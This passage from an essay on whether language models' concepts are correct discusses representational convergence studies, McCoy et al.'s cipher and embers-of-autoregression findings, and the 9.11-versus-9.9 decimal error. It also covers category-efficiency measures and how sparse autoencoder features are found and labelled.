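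One could also reply that the same objection would apply to truth. One could define a "shmtrue" belief as one that is either true and formed before 2030 or false and formed later, and then ask why we should want true beliefs rather than shmtrue ones. The answer "because it is true that truth matters" is as circular as the answer about naturalness, but few people would conclude that truth doesn't matter. This is a fair reply, although truth has practical support that naturalness sometimes lacks. A skater who overestimates the thickness of the ice may fall through it, and almost anyone with almost any purpose has a reason to avoid such mistakes. The people in the fluid universe, however, may never suffer from ignoring red and blue. So Dasgupta's objection does little to weaken the claim that natural concepts are better for nearly every purpose because they help people predict and explain, but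 it counts much more against the claim that they are better even for people they would not help.

Naturalness is also hard to apply to most of a language model's concepts. Nobody can define sentiment or high-quality code in terms of physics, so we can't compare the lengths of such definitions to tell whether a model's concept is more natural than ours. We need some other sign that a concept follows a real division.

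### Do different learners find the same similarities?

If learners with different data and training sort things in similar ways, that is one possible sign that some ways of dividing up the world are better whatever one's circumstances. Learners should agree like this if the world has real divisions and following them helps with prediction.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different kinds of data for different objectives are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and a network that learns from enough of either kind might recover the scene.

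"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks, since each further task rules some out. Larger networks are more likely to find a representation that works for all the tasks. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which further narrows the range of representations they are likely to learn.

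Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about an idealised world in which events follow one another and each event has exactly one image and one description. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. In the best solution, the similarity between two observations a and b is, up to a constant, log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))], which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose cows and grass each appear in 10 per cent of the records and appear together in 2 per cent, where chance would give 1 per cent. Ignoring the constant, their similarity is log 2, or about 0.7. Because images and descriptions correspond one to one, this number is the same for a network that learns from images and one that learns from descriptions.

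Real images and captions do not correspond like this. Huh and colleagues themselves ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their argument explains how convergence could happen, but we need measurements to find out whether it does.

They measured it by comparing neighbours. Take a set of pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and for each item i find the k items that are nearest to it in each model's internal activity. If V(i) is the set of neighbours in the vision model and L(i) the set in the language model, the overlap for that item is

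overlap(i) = |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

where the bars stand for the number of items the two sets have in common. The score for the two models is the average over all items, from 0 to 1.

Suppose we have six captioned pictures, of a whale, a dolphin, a cod, a cow, a horse and a sheep, and we compare each animal's two nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model, so k is 2. The whale's nearest neighbours are the dolphin and the cod in the vision model, and the dolphin and the cow in the language model. One of the two matches, so the whale scores 0.5. The dolphin also scores 0.5, because its neighbours are the whale and the cod in one model and the whale and the cow in the other. The remaining four animals have the same neighbours in both models, so each scores 1. The average is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the neighbours in the two models were unrelated, the expected score for n items would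 be k/(n − 1). Here that is 2/5, or 0.4.

Huh and colleagues compared language and vision models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, using each item's ten nearest neighbours. They found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks were also more like one another than those that did badly. The highest overlap between a language model and a vision model was 0.16, which is about sixteen times what chance would give but still fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

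The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a related claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. The exact positions of the molecules in a litre of gas soon stop affecting things far away, but the gas's temperature and pressure continue to affect them. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the world is like this, with only a few summary properties affecting things far away, and that a wide variety of learners will therefore form concepts of the same properties. This would explain convergence, but a high overlap of neighbours is only indirect evidence for it, because the measure does not show whether two models share concepts of such properties.

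### Does the agreement survive closer measurement?

Neighbour overlap ignores most of the distances between items in a model. Centred kernel alignment, one of the most common measures that use all of them, compares the similarities between every pair of items in one model with those in another. Huh and colleagues found only a weak trend when they used it. They preferred to count neighbours because, as they put it, the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter much.

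Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that such scores rise with the size of the models even if the models have nothing in common. When the number of test items stays the same, layers with more neurons score higher by chance. Deeper models also score higher by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more layers mean more pairs to choose from.

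They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and computing the best match again. They repeated this many times and chose a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), where s is the original score and c is the threshold. If s is below c, the calibrated score is zero. With a threshold of 0.30, an original score of 0.44 becomes 0.14/0.70, or 0.20.

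Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, calibration lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its alignment with vision models on measures that use all the distances. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also found that models with the same neighbours did not have the same distances to them. They proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which things are near each other.

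Even that may be too strong for fine distinctions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be near it only because the set contains nothing closer. With millions of pictures, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model may find a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the set to 15 million items and still compared the 10 nearest neighbours, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models both trained on images, or both on text, kept an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets.

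The overlap stayed steady when they set k to one per cent of the set's size, so that it grew with the set. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the difference. They also tested whether the trend that Huh and colleagues had reported continued in more recent language models. It did not continue on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where the old trend line predicted the models' alignment worse than a simple average would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

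*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with Gröger and colleagues about how far the agreement between models extends. The researchers connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two models shared. Although the tree spans the whole set of items, this overlap also increased with model size after calibration. When they required close agreement on distances, less than 6 per cent of the original overlap remained. They therefore think that models converge on which things are related, both nearby and overall, but much less on how far apart they are.

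The 6 per cent figure depends on a very strict standard. You and colleagues multiply each shared link by a weight, exp(−d/τ), where d is the difference between the logarithms of the two distances and τ sets the strictness. If the distances differ by 10 per cent, d is about 0.095. The link then keeps 39 per cent of its value with τ at 0.1, but less than a hundredth of one per cent with τ at 0.01, the setting used for the 6 per cent figure. At the milder setting, between 35 and 39 per cent of the overlap remained. Their better evidence is that the increase with model size flattened as the standard became stricter, which the choice of weights alone would not explain.

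In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compare all four studies and argue that the results conflict mainly because the studies measure different things. Every minimum spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. These links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the tree adds little to the evidence from neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues attribute the drop that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, which makes the test finer.

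Their criticism of the calibration matters more for the original hypothesis. The threshold for the best match over all layers rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, which can by itself remove the trend in centred kernel alignment. For one family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared models at a fixed layer, either halfway through or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that convergence on overall structure remains an open question. The evidence that models agree about broad neighbourhoods is much firmer, and all of these studies found some agreement of this kind.

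### From convergence to correctness

Even if models do converge, at least on broad similarities, that alone doesn't show that their concepts are correct. We would also have to show that the models agree because of how the world is divided and not because their circumstances were similar, and the models in these studies had a great deal in common.

Language models learn from text that people wrote using human concepts, so two models may both treat green things as alike because the writers did. Vision models are only partly independent of human concepts. Some in the comparison learned from images with human labels, and the CLIP models learned from images with captions. Huh and colleagues found that the CLIP models matched language models best. Even a vision model trained without words learns from photographs that people chose to take, and people tend to photograph things they have words for.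 Koepke and colleagues think that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect agreement on broad categories anyway.

The models also have similar designs. The vision models in the main comparison were all transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. If such networks favour simple solutions, what counts as simple depends on how they are built, so networks with the same bias may converge on a concept that differently built ones would not reach. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often want systems that resemble people, and that designs succeed partly because they suit available hardware. The test items also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the alignment fully, because a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives.

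The world may still play a part. But someone who thinks we can only understand concepts, and never judge them correct, would also expect learners in similar circumstances to form similar concepts. To decide between the two views, we need learners whose circumstances differ greatly. In these studies, vision and language models come closest to this, and they agree with each other less than models of the same kind do.

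Agreement about similarity is also not yet agreement about concepts. As Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, mention, Russian speakers have to choose between one word for lighter blue and another for darker blue, where English speakers can say "blue" for both. A Russian and an English speaker could agree exactly about how similar any two shades are and still draw different boundaries. Huh and colleagues report that the distances between colours in language models resemble both those in human perception and those that they computed from which colours occur together in images. This is impressive evidence of a shared layout of colours, but a layout does not tell us where blue ends. In the example of the six animals, the two models scored 0.83, although the whale was next to the cod in one and next to the cow in the other. (Listing the features in each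 model would not simply settle where its boundaries are, since even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can disagree.)

The measurements cannot rule out grue either, because every picture in every test set has already been observed. If one model sorted by green and another by grue, with t in 2030, their neighbours today could be identical, giving a perfect overlap of 1.

People have converged on a concept that zoologists reject, one that groups whales with fish. An older German word for the whale is "Walfisch", and the Chinese character for it contains the sign for a fish. Speakers of the two languages did not need to learn this grouping from each other. They had noticed a real similarity, although one could say that they converged on a mistake because, like the sailor, they all saw whales from the surface. Whales and cod both have streamlined bodies because that shape moves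 easily through water, so an engineer who designs submarines has as good a reason to group them together as a zoologist has to separate them.

Convergence can therefore be evidence that a concept follows some real pattern, which counts against the view that the world has no structure. It doesn't show that the pattern is the only one worth having a concept for. Huh and colleagues restrict their argument to systems that have to do well on many tasks, and allow that a system with one narrow task may do better with representations "detached from reality". If more capable models keep converging, the best explanation may be that certain concepts are useful for an unusually wide range of purposes. Such concepts would be better in most circumstances, which goes well beyond what Goodman allowed but falls short of what Sider wants.

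## Which facts about a model's training explain the concepts it has?

Learners in similar circumstances tend to form similar concepts, but we still need to know which circumstances lead to which concepts. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows a method for finding out from the study of animals. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds each year and digs them up months later, so we would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that relies much less on buried seeds.

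To explain a language model, McCoy and colleagues start from its training task, its training text and its type of network. The models they studied were transformers pre-trained to predict the next word of internet text. Developers had also trained these models to follow instructions, but McCoy and colleagues left this out because pre-training takes much longer and, they suppose, shapes a model more.

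### What a model's circumstances should lead us to expect

A language model receives a word such as "dog" as one or more numbers that stand for tokens, rather than as letters. Most tokenizers make a token out of any string of characters that occurs often enough, whatever the string means. A tokenizer might keep 12345 whole but cut 12346 into 123 and 46, as Ni explains in *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). We can see from the digits that the second number is one more than the first, but the model receives two lists with no tokens in common. So we should expect it to have difficulty with categories that depend on the letters inside a token, such as words with a double letter.

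A model can still learn such categories. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. The models spelled 99.8 and 99.9 per cent of them correctly.

A distinction that matters a million times in the pre-training text affects the total penalty for wrong predictions far more than one that matters twice. A model's most accurate categories should therefore be the ones that matter most often for prediction. According to Ni, most numbers in ordinary text are small integers, round numbers and common dates, while long numbers and scientific notation are rare. We should also expect the model to tend towards probable text, even when a task's only right answer is improbable.

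Post-training adds other rewards. Human ratings should strengthen the distinctions that raters notice and care about, such as between a polite refusal and a rude one. But if raters can't tell a valid proof from a merely convincing one, their ratings don't reward the model for separating the two. A program that checks answers does, at least in mathematics and computer code.

People wrote most of the text that a model learns from, and they wrote it for other people. We should expect the model to pick up the groupings that writers use, including outdated ones. We should also expect gaps where writers leave things out because every reader knows them or because they are hard to put into words. Few people have written down, for example, how far to lean when carrying a full bucket. Hertzberg separates facts about the surroundings in which people use words from facts about the people themselves,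 but this is hard to do for a language model, because the text that makes up its surroundings also shapes the model itself.

### Decoding probable and improbable sentences

In a shift cipher, we replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of thirteen, "whale" becomes "junyr". To decode a message, we move every letter back thirteen places, whatever the message is. A model that only followed this procedure would decode likely and unlikely messages equally well.

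McCoy and colleagues tested this with three sets of sentences. The first was 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, including "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which turned this sentence into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the third, they shuffled all but the first and last words of each sentence in the second set. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13 per cent of the shuffled ones.

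They had predicted a difference of this kind from the training task. A model that predicts text looks for the most probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is how well the input fits a possible output, and the second is how common that output is anyway. Suppose the model is unsure whether six coded letters stand for "jungle" or "bridge". The letters seem to fit "jungle" three times as well, but "bridge" is a hundred times as common in such a sentence. The model will then favour "bridge" by about 33 to 1. If it had worked out the letters perfectly, "bridge" would not fit them at all, and it wouldn't matter how common the word is.

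How common the task was also made a difference. A shift of thirteen, which people on internet forums use to hide spoilers, is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of two. Both models did much better with thirteen, although the two ciphers are equally simple. With a shift of twelve, which is also rare, GPT-4 decoded one sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The original sentence was about something not having been planned from the beginning.

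GPT-4's answer is wrong, but it is a fluent English sentence. Someone who knew the rule but made occasional mistakes would produce misspelt words. GPT-4 seems to have treated the coded message partly as a clue to what a person would be likely to write. The researchers could detect this only because they included sentences that nobody would write.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 in a follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher with a shift of thirteen ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. On rare versions of tasks, o1 did much better than earlier models and about as well as it did on common versions. But the difference between rare and common versions returned when the tasks were harder.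 For example, when every word began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. Rewards for correct reasoning therefore seem to have weakened the effects of next-word prediction without removing them, although OpenAI has not published the details of how it trained o1.

These models are old now, and a model that decodes every sentence correctly would show no difference in accuracy, though some sentences could still be harder for it. When o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words, it was always right. It was right 99.9 per cent of the time with the second letters, but used far more reasoning tokens. Researchers could look for the same pattern in newer models.

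### Why would a model rank 9.11 above 9.9?

Several language models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. As decimals, 9.9 is larger, because it equals 9.90. But version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, because the number after the point counts releases. Similarly, verse 9:11 of a book of the Bible comes after verse 9:9, and in American dates 9/11 comes after 9/9.

To order 9.11 and 9.9 as versions, we compare the digits after the point as whole numbers, 11 with 9. To order them as decimals, we first add zeros until both have equally many digits after the point, and then compare 11 with 90. The two methods always agree when the numbers already have equally many digits after the point, as with 9.3 and 9.7. Pairing each number from 9.1 to 9.9 with each number from 9.10 to 9.99 gives 810 pairs. As versions, the number with two digits after the point is higher in every pair. As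 decimals, it is higher in 441 pairs, lower in 360 and equal in 9. So a model that ordered decimals as versions would still be right on more than half of these pairs, and on every pair where the numbers have equally many digits after the point.

Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI models, found that units linked to Bible verses and dates were active when a model made this mistake. It also reported that the model compared numbers more accurately when the units for Bible verses were switched off, so they probably contribute to the error. This suggests that the model learned an ordering that is right for verses and version numbers, and applies it to decimals. The explanation is plausible because training text contains both kinds of number, often written in nearly the same way.

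A model's written reasoning sometimes follows the version procedure openly. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) prints an answer in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has to say whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model states that it is comparing decimal numbers, notes that both begin with 9, and then reasons that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8. By the standard it has just stated, its answer is wrong, although a model doesn't usually state the standard it is using so plainly. (Its written steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer.)

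Ni attributes the error to tokenization instead. A tokenizer often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so the model compares 11 with 9. This would produce the same mistake even if the training text contained no verse or version numbers. Both explanations could be true, since the tokenizer may make 11 a single unit while the training text teaches the model to treat such units as whole numbers.

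A model can make this error and still have some idea how large numbers are. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, report that models represent numbers digit by digit rather than by value. But the digits alone don't settle the order, because the same digits can be compared as version numbers or as decimals. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found information about size in seven small open models. When asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, the models answered between 50 and 70 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 50. Yet probes trained on the models' internal activity identified the larger number between 93 and 99 per cent of the time.

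Two of the models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, almost always named whichever number came second. Yuchi and colleagues began each test with one solved example, and they think these two models imitated its surface form. So a probe could read the comparison, but the models' answers did not use it well.

Yuchi and colleagues also mention in a footnote that models compared numbers in the same notation with perfect accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the 9.11 error, because one of their models was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports that this model gave the wrong answer for 9.8 and 9.11 every time in a question-and-answer format. The results may differ because the two papers tested different pairs of numbers.

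Sandoval also found that the same model was always right when the question came in a simpler format that labels the answer but not the question. The paper describes some of its results inconsistently, and repeating one question a thousand times with almost no randomness is not the same as running a thousand independent tests. But if the format does change the answer, tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because the numbers and their tokens stay the same. The format may affect which of two orderings the model uses.

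Ni lists the 9.11 error among the failures of the best models but gives no rate for it, and newer models may make it rarely. They still have trouble with numbers of unfamiliar length. On a collection of basic numerical tasks, GPT-5.4 gave the exact answer 77 per cent of the time for numbers of familiar length and 40 per cent for longer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82 and 50 per cent. We would expect this gap if accuracy depends on how often training required a particular kind of calculation.

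### What text leaves out

McCoy and colleagues include the lack of a body among the circumstances that should affect a language model. A person's concept of a lemon draws on its smell, its weight in the hand and the way its taste makes the face tighten. A model trained on text alone can draw only on what people have written about these things.

In a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Xu and others compared people's ratings of several thousand words with ratings from language models. The ratings covered, for example, how pleasant a word's meaning is, how much people experience the thing by smell, and how much they use their feet or hands to deal with it. The models' ratings were closest to people's on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, less close on sensory features, and least close on movement features. Models that were also trained on images were closer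 to people on visual features, as one would expect if the gap comes from the training data.

The gap is only partial, because text contains some information about what things look like. Huh and colleagues found that the distances between colours in language models resemble those in human perception. Writers mention orange more often near red than near blue, for example when they describe a sunset, so a model can learn which colours are similar without seeing any. People write less about how to hold a lemon, so a model has less text to learn that from.

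A model with such a gap may still apply the word "lemon" to exactly the things we do. It would differ from us in what it can infer about lemons, and we might not notice until someone asked a question whose answer depends on having held one.

### Are a model's categories more efficient than ours?

Categories save effort by leaving out detail. If a friend tells us that she saw a bird, we don't know whether it was a robin or a penguin, but one word for all birds is much easier to learn than a separate word for each of several thousand species. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, measure this trade-off with a formula:

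L = I(X; C) + β × D

Here X is a set of items and C is a way of sorting them into categories. The first term, complexity, is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives us about which item it is. For n items in categories of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, it is

I(X; C) = log₂ n − (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …)/n

The second term, distortion (D), measures the lost detail. Each item is a point in a space, and D is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category. β sets how much lost detail matters. A lower L means a more efficient set of categories.

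Suppose we have two words to cover the cod, the herring, the whale and the cow. We describe each animal by two numbers, the first for whether it lives in the sea and the second for whether it suckles its young, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The cod and the herring are both at (1, 0), the whale is at (1, 1) and the cow is at (0, 1). The sailor groups the whale with the cod and the herring and leaves the cow by itself. This grouping has a complexity of 2 − (3 × log₂ 3)/4, or about 0.81 bits, and a distortion of about 0.17. The zoologist groups the whale with the cow and the cod with the herring, which gives a complexity of 1 bit and a distortion of 0.125.

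| | Sailor's L | Zoologist's L |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.98 | 1.13 |
| β = 10 | 2.48 | 2.25 |
| β = 1, suckling counts as 3 instead of 1 | 2.31 | 1.13 |

The sailor's categories are more efficient if lost detail matters little, and the zoologist's are more efficient if it matters a lot. The zoologist's are also more efficient, even with β at 1, if we care more about anatomy and place animals that suckle their young three times as far from those that don't. If we could also choose the number of words, one category for all four animals would be best with β at 1, and three categories with β at 10. The formula doesn't determine which value of β to use or which differences between animals should count as large. Those choices depend on what we need the categories for.

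Other researchers have used a related formula to study how efficiently human languages name colours and animals. Shani and colleagues compared people's categories with those of more than 40 language models. They took the human categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. They then used an algorithm to sort each model's internal representations of the same words into as many clusters as there were human categories.

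The clusters overlapped considerably with the human categories. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They agreed much less with people about how typical an item is. People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is, so if a model agreed, "robin" should be nearer than "penguin" to "bird" in its representations. For most models that predict the next token, the correlation between nearness and human ratings was below 0.15. However, this test compared stored representations of single words, and a model might give ratings closer to people's if asked directly.

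Part of the difference may come from the training task. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT, an older model that learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. A version of BERT with 340 million weights also matched the human categories at least as well as models a hundred times its size. Shani and colleagues suggest that predicting the next token is worse for learning how words relate to their categories. But BERT also has a different design from the newer models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task. BERT's results do suggest that broad categories such as furniture and birds are easy to learn from text. Even methods that predate transformers and learn only from which words occur near one another matched the human categories about as well as many recent models.

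The models' clusters also had a lower L than the human categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues conclude from this that models compress information aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories because they need them for flexible reasoning. However, the test favours the models, because k-means, the algorithm that formed their clusters, reduces the squared distances from items to their cluster centres, and these distances are the distortion term in the formula. People didn't choose their categories to keep distances small in a model's representations, so we would expect the clusters to do better on this term even if people's categories were very efficient for people's purposes.

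Shani and colleagues also set β, the weight on lost detail, to 1, as though lost detail mattered equally to people and models. A biologist and a cook need different amounts of detail about birds, so we would have to measure what a person needs to know before judging their categories inefficient. The same applies to a model. If its task is to predict text, grouping penguins with robins matters to the extent that it makes the model's predictions worse, and squared distances between representations measure this only indirectly.

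### Does explaining a concept also justify it?

A nurse who asks a model which of two doses is larger needs the correct answer. If the model says 9.11 milligrams is more than 9.9, it is wrong, even if its training on Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9, helps explain the mistake.

Other explanations also give us a reason to approve of a concept. Suppose a model orders numbers like software versions, putting 9.11 after 9.9, because this helped it predict which release a list would mention next. This explanation shows us that the ordering is a good one for software releases. If the model compares 11 with 9 only because the tokenizer happened to split the numbers there, the explanation gives us no reason to approve of the ordering, just as pointing out that two keys are next to each other explains a typing mistake without justifying it.

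The preference for probable sentences is partly justified. When a word in a note is smudged, we are right to consider what the writer probably meant. Similarly, if a model decodes letters imperfectly, "bridge" may be its best guess for six unclear letters. But we would not guess if we could move every letter back thirteen places, so the preference is reasonable only for a model that cannot do this reliably.

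Explaining categories by their efficiency always partly justifies them, because efficient categories meet a need using few resources. But it justifies them only for that need. Someone who uses a model to sort medical records has no reason to accept its categories merely because they were efficient for predicting web pages.

The decimal ordering follows real differences in quantity, and the version ordering follows the real order in which a program's releases come out. Someone who believes in naturalness therefore can't call the decimal ordering better just because it follows a real difference. Neither ordering is mistaken by itself, and the model's error is using one where the question called for the other.

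### Could we invent a circumstance to explain any error?

McCoy and colleagues report that GPT-4 counted 30 letters where there were 29. They explain that people write the number 30 much more often than 29. If GPT-4 had counted 29 letters where there were 30, we could have explained it just as plausibly by saying that programmers often count from zero, so the thirtieth item in a list has the number 29. With so much training text to choose from, we can probably find something to fit any mistake.

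Wittgenstein needed only an invented circumstance, but the claim that a particular circumstance produced a model's concept is causal and needs evidence. McCoy and colleagues accept that explaining things by their purpose has sometimes misled biologists.

The researchers' own explanation is better supported than a story made up afterwards. They derived their predictions from the training task, and they estimated how common each cipher is in internet text separately from how well the models decoded it. They also compared cases that were as similar as possible except in probability. If GPT-4 had decoded shuffled sentences as well as ordinary ones, their prediction would have failed. They used the spelling test to check a rival explanation, that the models couldn't decode letters because they only receive tokens.

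A prediction can succeed for a reason other than the one proposed. Ni predicted that extra reasoning would improve models' calculations more than their recognition of what numbers mean, since reasoning cannot change the tokens a model receives. With unfamiliar numbers, Gemini 3, a Google model, gained about 29 percentage points on calculation and 9 on recognition. But models were already better at recognition, which left less room to improve. Ni also found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models have different weak points with numbers, and attributes this to their tokenizers. These models also differ in their data, training and design, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference is responsible.

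The explanation of the 9.11 error by Bible verses and version numbers makes a more exact prediction. A model that always ordered decimals this way should wrongly put 8.12 above 8.7. Sandoval reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got this pair right in both formats, and also 7.85 and 7.9. But the same model got 10.9 and 10.11 wrong in the question-and-answer format. The amount written about the attacks of 11 September 2001 wouldn't explain this error even if it explained the one with 9.11. Sandoval's paper has inconsistencies, so someone should repeat the test on all 810 pairs before we draw a firm conclusion. If the results hold, the model uses the version ordering for decimals only sometimes, and we would need to explain when.

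Switching off the units for Bible verses can show that those units contribute to the error, but not that Bible verses in the training text are the reason the model has those units or uses them for decimals. Fine-tuning has a similar limit. When Yuchi and colleagues trained their seven models on comparisons between mixed notations, average accuracy rose from 57 to 92 per cent, and to 95 per cent when they also rewarded the models for clear internal representations of the comparison. This shows that further training can largely correct the weakness, but not what in the original training caused it.

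To find the cause, researchers would have to vary the training itself. They could train two small models that differ only in whether the training text contains Bible references and version numbers, and another two that differ only in whether the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. If the model trained without Bible references and version numbers ranked 9.11 above 9.9 just as often, researchers would have to stop attributing the error to that text.

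## Do interpretability methods reveal the model's categories or the researcher's?

Researchers can blame the 9.11 error on units for Bible verses only if they are right about what those units are for. The parts of a network have no labels. Researchers use some method to divide its activity into units, and then they or another language model describe each unit in words. A category they report may be one the model uses, but it may also come from the method or the description.

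### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual neurons make poor units of analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Researchers separate the features with sparse autoencoders, which usually learn more features than the layer has neurons but activate only a few at a time.

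Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out the calculation in two steps. If x is the list of activations in a layer, then

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant for each feature, and applies a function σ that sets low values to zero. The result, f, lists how active each feature is. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by the feature's activity and adds the results to give x̂, a reconstruction of the original activations.

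Training adjusts the weights and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × S(f)

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty. In the simplest version, S(f) is the sum of all the features' activities, and λ sets the penalty's weight. A popular version called TopK replaces the penalty by keeping only the k most active features and setting the rest to zero.

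Researchers don't specify which features the autoencoder should find, but the penalty favours some over others. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. Suppose blue things raise the activation of one neuron, square things raise that of another, and a blue square produces the activations (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for blue and (0, 1) for square reconstructs this exactly, with activities of 3 and 4. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.7. If the dictionary also has the direction (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone can reconstruct the same activations with an activity of 5, and the penalty falls to 0.5. So training favours a feature for blue squares, even if the model only ever uses colour and shape separately. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn six features, one for each colour and each shape, and a larger one might learn nine,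 one for each combination.

### How a feature gets its name

To name a feature, researchers collect passages that strongly activate it and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They can then test the label by checking whether a language model can use it to pick out the passages that activate the feature.

Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, labelled "transit infrastructure", that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. As with the sentiment neuron, what looks like a mistake depends on the label. With this label, the response to wormholes looks like a mistake, since nobody has ever built one. If we instead called the feature "ways of getting from one place to another", wormholes would belong, but so would horses and staircases, and we would have to check whether the feature responds to those. Both labels might do well on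 a test with ordinary passages, because few such passages mention wormholes or staircases. Whoever chooses between the labels decides where the model's category ends, and may do so without noticing.

The choice of test passages also affects how well a label scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that labels scored significantly worse when tested only on randomly selected passages, without the ones that activated the feature most, though they still scored better than labels for the units that other methods found. A label written from the strongest examples may therefore describe a category's central cases well but its borderline cases badly.

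There is also no agreed standard for when a feature captures a concept. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the lack of a theory of how a model's internal activity relates to human concepts.

### What changes with the size of the dictionary?

As a dictionary grows, broad features tend to split into narrower ones. Researchers at Anthropic found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three features in a larger dictionary, including one for digits. Splitting alone is no reason to distrust the method, because people also have both broad concepts like "bird" and narrow ones like "robin", and a larger vocabulary has more of the narrow ones.

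Leask and colleagues tested the stronger hypothesis that a large enough dictionary would contain the one correct list of a model's features. They call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that cannot be divided further. They trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it must have been missing information. Others made the reconstructions worse, because the smaller dictionary already contained the same information in another form.

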